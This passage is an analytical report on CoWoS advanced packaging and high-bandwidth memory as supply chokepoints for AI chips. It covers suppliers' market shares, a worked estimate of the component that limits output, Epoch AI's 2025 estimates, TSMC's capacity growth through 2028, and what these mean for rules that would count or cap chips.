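# Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as chokepoints in AI chip supply: how long they last and what rules can rest on them

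## What packaging and high-bandwidth memory do in an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. It comes as a single package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with several stacks of memory beside them. Very few companies supply the memory or the advanced packaging that joins it to the logic dies. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of vertical stacks of DRAM dies connected by wiring through the silicon. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Advanced packaging connects the memory and logic dies so closely that they work almost as one chip. For AI accelerators, that mostly means CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

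Shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the output of AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The US government put HBM under export controls in December 2024. Because packaging and HBM each have few suppliers, an international agreement could use either one to count or cap AI chips. A common objection is that neither will last as a point of control, because factories expand, rivals catch up and engineers design around whatever is scarce. These are separate developments, and each may come at a different time for packaging than for memory.

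### From wafer to finished accelerator

NVIDIA builds its B300 accelerator from two logic dies, with 208 billion transistors between them, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold 288 gigabytes. TSMC first makes the logic dies on silicon wafers in a factory called a fab, using a process it calls 4NP. Each die is about as large as lithography allows, because the tools that project circuit patterns onto a wafer cover at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The older H100's single die, at 814 square millimetres, was already close to that limit.

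Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Its *Methodology* for a dataset on chip components gives 10 weeks, and its *FAQ* on the same dataset gives 12. Much of the gap probably comes from different starting points. The 10 weeks start when the wafer is finished and cover one to four weeks of testing and cutting plus about eight weeks for everything afterwards, so the wafer would still be in the fab 16 weeks before shipment.

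Memory makers produce DRAM dies separately, on wafers in their own fabs. They etch holes through the silicon and fill them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which carry signals between the stacked layers. According to ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, SK Hynix then thins the wafers, works on their back sides, cuts them into dies and tests each finished stack before packaging, so that a bad stack does not waste an expensive interposer. SK Hynix holds the layers together by injecting a liquid between them and hardening it. A base die at the bottom of the stack handles the traffic between the memory and the processor. The B300's stacks each have twelve DRAM dies, up from the eight that were typical in 2023.

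The logic and the memory are joined about eight weeks before shipment. In CoWoS, TSMC places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and then fixes the interposer to a package substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. TSMC does this work on whole wafers, so analysts state CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, the same unit they use for fabs.

CoWoS comes in three versions. In CoWoS-S the whole interposer is silicon, up to about 2,700 square millimetres, roughly three times the area a lithography tool can expose at once. For anything larger, TSMC's *CoWoS®* page recommends CoWoS-R, which replaces the silicon with polymer and copper layers with lines two micrometres wide, or CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be finer. Patel and colleagues note that the silicon interposer is only 100 micrometres thick and cracks more easily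 as it gets bigger. A failure at this stage can also destroy working logic dies and memory that other factories spent months making.

Final assembly and testing take the remaining weeks. In the *Business* section of its 2026 annual report, NVIDIA names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products.

Engineers call making dies the front end and packaging and testing them the back end. Outside companies known as OSATs, such as ASE and Amkor, do much of the world's back-end work. AI chips don't fit this division well. Memory makers both make the HBM dies and stack them, which is a kind of packaging, and TSMC patterns its interposers using lithography, normally a front-end process, in plants it calls backend fabs. A rule that covers "packaging" without saying which kinds could therefore include HBM stacking or miss it.

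### Why the memory has to sit so close

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes this phase, called decode, as inherently limited by memory.

By a rough calculation, a B300 running a model with 70 billion weights for one user leaves its computing units idle more than 99 percent of the time. If each weight is stored in one byte, reading them all once to produce a token takes 8.75 milliseconds at the chip's memory speed of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for that token, about two operations per weight, takes less than 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed of 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

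Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, express the relation through the roofline model:

throughput ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the peak arithmetic speed, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the workload performs per byte fetched. When I is below P/B, faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the workload. For the B300 at 8-bit precision, P/B is 625 operations per byte, while serving the single user above takes about two.

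Operators close part of the gap by serving many users at once, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each user. But each user also adds a key-value cache, the stored intermediate results of the conversation so far, which the processor has to reread as well. Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 42.9 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at a context of 128,000 tokens and 16-bit precision. Once the model's weights are loaded, a B300 has room for about five such caches, so memory capacity is a limit as well as bandwidth.

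Training, like reading a prompt, processes many tokens in parallel, and Ma and Patterson describe such work as often limited by arithmetic. But Patel and colleagues count training as memory-intensive because the models are so large. Poor memory probably reduces a chip's value more for serving models than for training them, which matters for rules aimed mainly at training.

HBM gets its high bandwidth from having many wires. Ma and Patterson compare a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, with a DDR5 module, the plug-in memory of ordinary servers, when each wire in both carries 6.4 gigabits per second. The module has 64 data wires and delivers 51 gigabytes per second, while the stack has 2,048 and delivers 1,638. The B300, which uses the previous generation, HBM3E, has 8,192 data wires across its eight stacks.

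Ordinary packaging has no room for that many connections. The wiring on a conventional package substrate is about ten times coarser than on a silicon interposer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip design is pushing advanced chip packaging to its limits*, and HBM's contact points keep getting closer together. Signals between HBM and the processor also travel only millimetres, compared with centimetres for ordinary memory, and the shorter path takes far less energy per bit. So HBM in its usual form needs CoWoS or something very like it, and for several years a shortage of either HBM or CoWoS has been enough to keep accelerators from being finished.

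### Who makes each part

TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI uses a range of 85 to 95 percent for processes of 5 nanometres and below. Samsung is the other foundry NVIDIA names in its annual report.

Samsung has overtaken Micron as the second-largest supplier of HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64 percent a year earlier. Over the same period Samsung rose from 15 to 33 percent and Micron fell from 21 to 18. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export policy, puts the three firms' combined share of HBM wafer production at 97 percent. China's CXMT is the most advanced company outside these three.

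Packaging is the most concentrated of the three. Other firms, including Intel, Samsung and ASE, have comparable processes, but in 2023 Patel and colleagues found only CoWoS in high-volume use, apart from some Baidu accelerators that used Samsung's version. Epoch AI still describes CoWoS as the technology behind virtually all high-end AI accelerators.

| Step | Front or back end | Main suppliers | Weeks before shipment |
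|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Front end | TSMC, about 90% | About 16; 10 from the finished wafer |
| HBM | Front end for the DRAM dies, back end for the stacking | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | At least 8 |
| CoWoS | Back end | TSMC, nearly all | About 8 |
| Final assembly and test | Back end | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet and others | Last weeks |

SK Hynix now builds the base die of its HBM4 on a TSMC logic process, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration*. TSMC is therefore involved in the logic, the packaging and part of the memory, while the DRAM itself still comes from firms based in South Korea and the United States. This means that a rule applied through TSMC needs Taiwan's cooperation, while South Korea and the United States would have to cooperate on a rule covering HBM.

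### Bottleneck and chokepoint

A bottleneck is the component whose shortage limits output at a given time. A chokepoint is a production step controlled by so few companies that a rule applied to it can cover all output, whether or not the step is scarce. Much writing on chip policy uses the words interchangeably, but in 2023 they did not describe the same step.

That summer the H100 was sold out into the following year. TSMC made the chip's logic die at Fab 18 in Tainan, on lines shared with its other 5-nanometre-class processes. Demand for PCs and phones had slumped, and Patel and colleagues report that utilisation of the 5-nanometre process had dropped below 70 percent. NVIDIA took advantage of this spare capacity to order wafers well before it could use them. TSMC kept the almost fully processed wafers in what the trade calls a die bank until there was enough packaging capacity to turn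 them into accelerators. CoWoS and HBM had no comparable spare capacity, because most demand for them already came from AI.

The logic fab was then a chokepoint but not a bottleneck. An inspector at Fab 18 could have counted every H100 die in the world, but a regulator who cut NVIDIA's wafer allocation by a tenth would at first only have shrunk the die bank, the stock of dies waiting to be packaged. CoWoS was both a chokepoint and a bottleneck, because nearly all output passed through it and each wafer of capacity that TSMC withheld would have meant fewer accelerators within a couple of months.

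A part can also limit output when many firms make it. A shortage of a connector made by fifty firms would limit output just as surely, but there would be no small group of suppliers to regulate.

### What "short-lived" can mean

In the plainest sense, a chokepoint ends when the shortage ends. This has partly happened for packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies CoWoS packaging as the main constraint from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC's expansion then eased that constraint, and HBM became the tighter of the two. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency analysis that projects it will last until at least the end of that year. How quickly a shortage can end depends on expansion time, which is the time between deciding to add capacity and getting qualified output from it.

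Scarcity matters most to rules that rely on the market to limit output. While buyers want every HBM stack produced, an analyst can estimate the number of accelerators from the supply of stacks, and there is little spare capacity for building undeclared accelerators. Both advantages shrink as supply catches up with demand. A legal cap set below current output depends less on market conditions, because the cap itself makes the component scarce.

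Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM in a year, but the number of companies a regulator has to deal with stayed the same. Export controls, licensing and factory inspections work by reaching everyone who makes the component, so a fourth qualified producer would matter more to them than a shift in share among the existing three, especially if it were in a country that does not take part. AI Frontiers places CXMT three to four years behind the leaders in HBM. CXMT's share of the ordinary DRAM market rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research. A long shortage may end the concentration of HBM supply sooner, because buyers who cannot get enough from three firms have a strong reason to help a fourth.

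Designers may also stop needing the component, and a rule can then fail even if the shortage and the old suppliers remain. The risk is greatest when the component is the rule's anchor, the physical quantity or facility to which the rule is tied, as when a rule defines an AI chip as a processor on a silicon interposer. In 2026 the standards body JEDEC published SPHBM4, a form of HBM4 that can sit on an ordinary organic substrate because it sends the same data over only 512 signals, each running four times as fast. Chips built that way would fall outside such a definition. They would still contain HBM4 DRAM dies, so the standard does not ease the memory shortage, as Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* points out. A rule that counted those dies would still cover the chips.

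Avoiding external memory has proved harder. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, designed processors around SRAM, fast memory on the logic die, so that they wouldn't need HBM or any other external DRAM. Language models soon grew too large to fit in the on-chip memory, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

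## Finding which component limits AI chip output

To find the bottleneck, an analyst calculates how many finished chips the supplies of logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM could each support, and looks for the smallest number. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to get because TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity and memory makers rarely report HBM revenue separately.

### The smallest of three ceilings

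Each component puts a ceiling on monthly output, and the lowest ceiling is the most that the industry can make:

maximum output = p × min(L × d × y / n, C × k, M / m)

L is the supply of logic wafers, d the number of dies on each wafer, y the share of those dies that work, and n the number of dies in one chip. C is the supply of CoWoS wafers and k the number of packages that fit on each. M is the supply of HBM in gigabytes and m the amount in one chip. The packaging yield p is the share of packages that pass testing. It applies to all three ceilings because the dies and memory in a failed package are lost too.

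NVIDIA's B200, the model before the B300, is a convenient example because Epoch AI has published the inputs to an estimate of its production cost. The chip has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of HBM. About 62 of these dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, and Epoch AI's central guess is that 60 percent of them work. A rough layout of the two dies and eight memory stacks suggests 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI uses a range of 65 to 95 percent for packaging yield, and this example uses 90 percent.

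This example assumes monthly supplies of 230,000 logic wafers, 58,000 CoWoS wafers and 210 million gigabytes of HBM. These are roughly Epoch AI's estimates of world supply in the third quarter of 2025, counting only the 5-nanometre family of processes for logic and assuming that all HBM costs $15 per gigabyte. The example uses all of this supply for a single type of chip, so its totals are far above real production.

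| Component | Monthly supply | Enough for this many B200s | Enough for this many B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 230,000 | 3.85 million | 3.85 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 58,000 | 835,000 | 835,000 |
| HBM | 210 million GB | 984,000 | 656,000 |

Packaging limits B200 output to 835,000 chips a month. More logic wafers would not raise that number, and more CoWoS wafers would raise it by at most 18 percent before memory became the limit.

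The B300 has the same number of dies and memory stacks but 50% more memory, 288 gigabytes. If NVIDIA switches its whole output to the B300, HBM becomes the bottleneck and output falls to 656,000, even though no supplier has cut production. A design decision can therefore shift the bottleneck much faster than anyone could build or close a factory.

Raising packaging yield from 65 to 95 percent would lift B200 output from about 603,000 to 882,000 a month. Packaging would still be the bottleneck, because a higher yield raises all three output limits by the same proportion.

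The logic ceiling in the table is misleadingly high because it assumes that phone and PC makers give up every wafer. If AI companies could get only a tenth of the wafers, logic would support 385,000 chips and would be the bottleneck. Making enough B300s to use all the HBM would take about 17 percent of the logic wafers. Whether logic limits output therefore depends on how many wafers AI companies can win from other buyers.

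### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Outsiders don't know how suppliers divide their output among customers, so in a 2026 study Epoch AI started from the number of chips made. It calculated how much of each component those chips had used and divided that by the world's supply. The study covers the four largest designers of AI chips: NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon.

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from the revenue companies report for each business segment, using estimated selling prices and an assumed mix of products. For NVIDIA and AMD, it adds the growth in inventory, because unsold and half-built chips have also used components. A later version of the estimate adds chips left unsold because of export restrictions. NVIDIA wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s, a model it made for China. At production cost, that amounts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

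Epoch AI uses the terms of the formula above in reverse to calculate the components needed for a given number of chips. At the example's yields, a thousand B200s need about 60 logic wafers and 69 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, multiplying gigabytes by price, because the available figures for total HBM supply are in dollars.

The supplies have to come from the right months. With a lag of 16 weeks for logic, the chips shipped in 2025 drew on wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch AI builds that window from a third of 2024's production and two thirds of 2025's. For HBM and CoWoS the shift is eight weeks. The three supply figures then come from different kinds of evidence:

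- For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scales up for the tenth or so of the market that TSMC doesn't hold. The result is 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at each year's end, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
- For HBM, it relies on Micron's public estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and arrives at $31.6 billion for the shifted window.

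Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a lowest, most likely and highest value, draws at random from those ranges, and recalculates the shares. The later version repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the median and the range containing 90 percent of the results. That range reflects uncertainty in the inputs, but it doesn't account for errors in the model itself, such as a missing component.

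The four designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 percent of its HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers.

When Epoch AI launched its quarterly data explorer in May 2026, it put the four designers' share of CoWoS at roughly 80 to 85 percent. This figure conflicts less with the higher one than it seems to, because it describes the months after the shortage eased. The quarterly estimates put the share at 98 percent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then at 83, 86 and 84 percent in the remaining quarters of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, the share is about 87 percent.

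Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the supply figure. Eighty-seven percent of calendar 2025's capacity is about 560,000 wafers. The earlier study's supply figure, 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, covers a period that starts two months earlier, when TSMC had less capacity. Dividing 560,000 by that figure gives a share between 90 and 97 percent. Citing "over 90 percent" as evidence that packaging was still the bottleneck at the end of 2025 is therefore a misreading.

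### Why buyers could get more logic but had to wait for packaging

AI chips would use most of the world's HBM and CoWoS even in a glut, because few other products need them, so their high share of each isn't by itself evidence of a shortage. The shares are more useful for measuring how much capacity AI companies could take from other buyers. In 2025 they could have taken nearly nine tenths of advanced logic capacity, but very little of the capacity for HBM or CoWoS.

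TSMC makes phone processors and AI dies with the same processes, so it can use wafer slots that phone companies give up to make AI dies. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together. It calls logic a softer constraint because designers could outbid other customers without waiting for new fabs. Once AI companies were using nearly all CoWoS capacity, there was little left to win from other customers, so further growth had to come from new lines.

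In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel groups memory with logic because memory makers could move capacity from phones and PCs to AI. But a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). The maker also has to stack the dies, which ordinary DRAM doesn't require.

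Who gets TSMC's capacity depends on more than price. Dylan Patel says TSMC has not raised prices as memory makers have, and that NVIDIA secured its large allocation by placing non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. Chiam and colleagues find that TSMC puts AI customers ahead of consumer electronics, partly because their larger dies and more complex packages bring in more money. But Patel says TSMC would rather give wafers to server CPUs, a steadier business, than to AI accelerators. How far the logic ceiling can rise in a given year therefore depends partly on TSMC's commercial judgment.

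The capacity that AI chip makers can take from phones and PCs has also shrunk. Patel notes that NVIDIA is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and argues that little of that capacity is left.

### From packaging to memory to logic

Packaging, the main bottleneck in 2023, was in acute shortage again in late 2024 and early 2025. NVIDIA was then moving to its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300 and needs the newer CoWoS-L process. Yields on that process were low at first, until a change to one of the masks fixed the problem in late 2024, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2025, trade reports described stocks building up in the older CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L stayed tight, so a single figure for "CoWoS" can combine a surplus in one version with a shortage in another.

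Memory supply tightened as packaging supply eased. The four designers' share of the world's HBM rose from between 64 and 68 percent through 2024 to about 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the fourth. Part of the rise came from the end of HBM sales to China, which left more for American designers. The rest came from newer chips using more memory. The B300 in the worked example has 3.6 times as much as an H100. NVIDIA's share of the world's HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025.

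Spending also shifted toward memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent and logic stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Their total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that chip's cost to HBM, $1,100 to packaging, $900 to the logic dies and about $1,000 to dies and memory lost in failed packages.

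These cost shares do not identify the bottleneck. Packaging was less than a fifth of the cost even when it limited output. Doubling its price would add about 17 percent to the cost of a B200, a small sum compared with what a buyer loses by not having the chip. A shortage of a cheap component is more likely to lengthen waiting times than to make demand collapse.

Logic wafers were no longer easy to get in 2026. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that all the main accelerator families were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre processes that year. They expected AI chips, together with their accompanying CPUs and networking chips, to take just under 60 percent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC was by then sizing its CoWoS lines to the logic wafers it could supply, and they judged packaging tight but easing. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had relayed a message in January from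 a customer's customer that TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck, according to Dolphin Research's summary of an earnings call.

This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast of a memory shortage through 2027 if the limits set by logic and memory are close together, as they appear to be from the available numbers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the year's 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were available. Dylan Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 3-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At that ratio, the roughly 109,000 transferred wafers would need nearly 340,000 more DRAM wafers, in a year when memory makers had no spare DRAM.

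In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, as were TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes. TSMC was converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, according to a Chinese transcript of its October earnings call. On the same call, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

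Production is easier to estimate when logic, memory and packaging are all nearly used up, because a count of any one then gives an upper limit not far above actual output. In 2023, by contrast, a count of logic dies would have badly overstated the number of accelerators because it would have included the die bank.

### How the diagnosis goes wrong

The CoWoS figures depend on analysts' guesses about capacity, which range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month for the end of 2025 and vary almost as much, in proportion, for the year before. If the four designers used 560,000 wafers in 2025, they took about 93 percent of that year's capacity by the low guesses and about 81 percent by the high ones. The shortage could therefore have been severe or moderate.

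Epoch AI checks its results against outside estimates and mostly finds close agreement. For example, it estimates that NVIDIA used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google's chips in 2025, the two estimates are further apart, at 81,000 and 96,000 wafers. Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trade site SemiWiki supplies both capacity figures used in the model and customer shares that Epoch AI compares with the model's output.

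A model that includes only TSMC's packaging lines will also increasingly understate supply as other companies package more AI chips. Chiam and colleagues report that NVIDIA had Amkor package H200s intended for China, and that Google's and Amazon's chips are beginning to use Intel's EMIB packaging.

The HBM that the four designers don't use may not be spare, either. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went elsewhere. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in December alone. HBM may therefore have been scarcer in 2024 than the four designers' share of 64 to 68 percent suggests.

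Sellers' statements are a poor substitute for these estimates. Wei repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 85 percent of it from the second quarter of 2025. Other customers may have used the rest, or booked it without using it. According to Dylan Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more wafers, TSMC said it was sold out but might find 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. "Sold out" usually means that orders cover planned output, so a supplier may still be able to produce more through better yields and faster lines, or reallocate output among customers. A supplier negotiating long contracts also has little reason to play down a shortage.

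Measuring HBM in dollars also introduces errors. Epoch AI has to assume a price to convert each chip's memory into dollars, while the market total reflects what buyers paid. If it assumes $15 per gigabyte and the true average is $14, a reported share of 90 percent should be 84 percent. Comparisons over time are even less reliable because prices change. The HBM market nearly doubled in value between 2024 and 2025, but a rise in contract prices would increase that figure even if no more stacks were sold. A rule that limits or counts memory needs figures in gigabytes or stacks, which would have to come from the manufacturers.

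Estimates of AI's share of advanced logic also depend on which processes and chips are counted. The share is about 12 percent in Epoch AI's study and just under 60 percent in the estimate by Chiam and colleagues for the following year. AI demand grew, but Epoch AI pools the 3- and 5-nanometre processes and counts only accelerators, while Chiam and colleagues look at 3-nanometre wafers alone and include related chips. Pooling processes can hide a shortage in the one that new chips need.

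A model that includes only three components also cannot identify a bottleneck in a fourth. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) identifies ABF substrates as an additional bottleneck. These are the package substrates under the interposer, named after the insulating film between their layers. Larger chips need larger substrates. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced agreements with the manufacturers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more substrate capacity.

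Stocks between production steps would be better evidence than any of these shares, because parts accumulate while they wait for whatever is short. A build-up of logic dies at TSMC suggests that packaging or memory is short, while a build-up of finished HBM stacks at a chip designer suggests that something other than memory is. A build-up of finished chips suggests a problem outside the supply chain. For example, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval. NVIDIA's accounts give only dollar totals: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026. Epoch AI therefore has to guess how much of the raw materials is HBM and how much of the unfinished goods has reached packaging. A regulator with the power to request unit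 counts from NVIDIA and TSMC could replace both guesses with data.

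## How fast packaging capacity grows

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 14,500 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to a likely 130,000 at the end of 2026, a ninefold rise in three years. TSMC needs about 12 to 18 months to add a line where it already has floor space, and about two years if it has to construct a building first. The packaging shortage eased in 2025 but returned in 2026 because demand kept up with the new lines.

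### The steps of adding a CoWoS line

The slowest step is getting a building with a clean room, and TSMC has shortened it by buying one. In August 2024 it agreed to buy an LCD plant in Tainan from Innolux, which it renamed AP8. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) projected small-scale production by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase. By June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* listed the plant among TSMC's working packaging sites, so first output took at most 22 months.

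AP8 is also very large. Supply-chain sources estimated in 2024 that it had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month of capacity, which they expected TSMC to split among several packaging processes. Tom's Hardware now expects more than 40,000 wafers per month of CoWoS alone by late 2026, so CoWoS has probably taken most of the building. That much CoWoS capacity would be nearly a third of TSMC's total, and more than the whole company had at the end of 2024.

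TSMC started from bare ground at Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. Construction began in May 2024, the steel frame was going up by December, and the site (AP7) was on the same list of working plants in June 2026, 25 months after the start. Judging by these dates, converting an old building saved at most nine months. The comparison is imperfect because TSMC plans to use much of Chiayi for SoIC, a process that stacks dies, and because the 25 months exclude choosing the site and getting permits.

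TSMC can order tools before construction is finished. In July 2026 the wait for tools was at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Some of these tools come from small Taiwanese firms. In 2024 TechSpot, a technology news site, named GPTC and Scientech as likely suppliers of the equipment that treats wafers with liquids, and said Scientech had a strong position in CoWoS orders.

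Toolmakers feared that summer that they would deliver late, because TSMC had given them a forecast of its needs for 2027 but had not yet divided the orders among them. A machine ordered in August 2026 with a nine-month wait would arrive in May 2027, leaving little time to get it into production by the end of that year. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), six days after Chen's report, finance chief Wendell Huang said that the company plans with its suppliers well in advance and that he foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion. Each side had a reason to slant its account, since the toolmakers were waiting for orders and TSMC was reassuring investors.

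Once the tools arrive, TSMC installs them and checks that they give the same results as its existing lines. It doesn't publish how long this takes, but AP8's schedule gives a rough limit. If TSMC ordered tools on the day it agreed to buy the building, and they took seven to nine months to arrive, another seven to nine months remained before the planned first output. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has cut the time to validate new tools and reach volume production by more than 20 percent, using software that compares and adjusts machine settings. The same article reports a 30 percent cut in the time from developing a CoWoS version to mass-producing it. It doesn't give the original times, so neither cut can be converted into months.

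The last step is raising volume and yield. AP8 needs about a year to go from small-scale production to its full planned output.

| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Converted building, purchase to first output | 16 to 22 months, including tools and qualification | AP8 |
| New building, ground-breaking to operation | Up to 25 months, including tools and qualification | Chiayi |
| Tool delivery | At least 7 to 9 months | Toolmakers, July 2026 |
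| Installation and qualification | Up to 7 to 9 months | Inferred from AP8's schedule |
| Growth to full volume | About a year | AP8, end of 2025 to late 2026 |

Better yield can add little more capacity. TSMC's largest package in volume production covers 5.5 reticles, a reticle being the area that a lithography tool can expose at once. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, a report on the company's technology symposium in May 2026, gives the package's yield as 98 percent. That yield produces about 9 percent more chips than the 90 percent assumed in the B200 example, with no new tools. Raising it further could add at most another 2 percent, so further growth has to come from new lines. Larger packages may also start with lower yields, as CoWoS-L did in 2024.

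### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC announces only growth rates, so the table below uses outsiders' figures for capacity at the end of each year. Growth is calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| End of | Wafers per month | Growth in the year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | Analysts' estimates |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% | Analysts' estimates |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% | Analysts' estimates |
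| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 86% | Investors' forecast, June 2026 |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | 54% or more | Target, from toolmakers citing TSMC |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 30% or less | Plan, from press reports |

The growth rates are less certain than they look. Capacity grew by between 63 and 114 percent in 2025, depending on which ends of the ranges are right.

The forecast for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese financial site's repost of a Taiwanese trade report, gives toolmakers' figures. They put capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, and they say TSMC raised its target for the end of 2026 from 110,000 to more than 130,000. For 2027, they regard 200,000 as the low end, while market optimists hope for 240,000 to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's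 *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Taiwanese report, reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 only by 2028, about a year later than the optimists hope.

In October 2024 TSMC said that CoWoS capacity would double that year and again in 2025. The estimates show faster growth than that in 2024 and slightly slower growth in 2025. In May 2026 TSMC said that capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years of growth at 80 percent multiply capacity by about 19, so a level of 200,000 in 2027 implies at most about 10,600 in 2022. That fits well with the estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023. This agreement supports the general level of the estimates, but the toolmakers' numbers come partly from TSMC, so the two sets are not independent.

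The table shows monthly capacity at the end of December, so estimates of annual production need to account for growth during the year. If capacity rises in a straight line from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month during 2026, TSMC can process about 1.2 million wafers that year. Multiplying the December figure by twelve gives 1.56 million, which is 30 percent too high.

### How the forecasts of 2024 turned out

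Forecasts made in late 2024 were fairly good for the end of 2025 but poor for the end of 2026. In October 2024, TechSpot cited reports of 80,000 wafers per month for 2025 and 140,000 to 150,000 for 2026. In December, TrendForce cited institutional investors' forecasts of 70,000 for 2025 and 90,000 for 2026.

For 2025, December's forecast fell in the middle of later estimates, and October's was about 14 percent too high. For 2026, December's now looks about 30 percent too low and October's about 12 percent too high. October's figure for 2026 was some 60 percent higher than December's, though the forecasts were made only two months apart. The expansion times above explain the difference in accuracy between the two years. Capacity for the coming year depends mostly on buildings under way and tools on order, which suppliers can see, while capacity two years out depends on decisions TSMC hasn't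 made yet.

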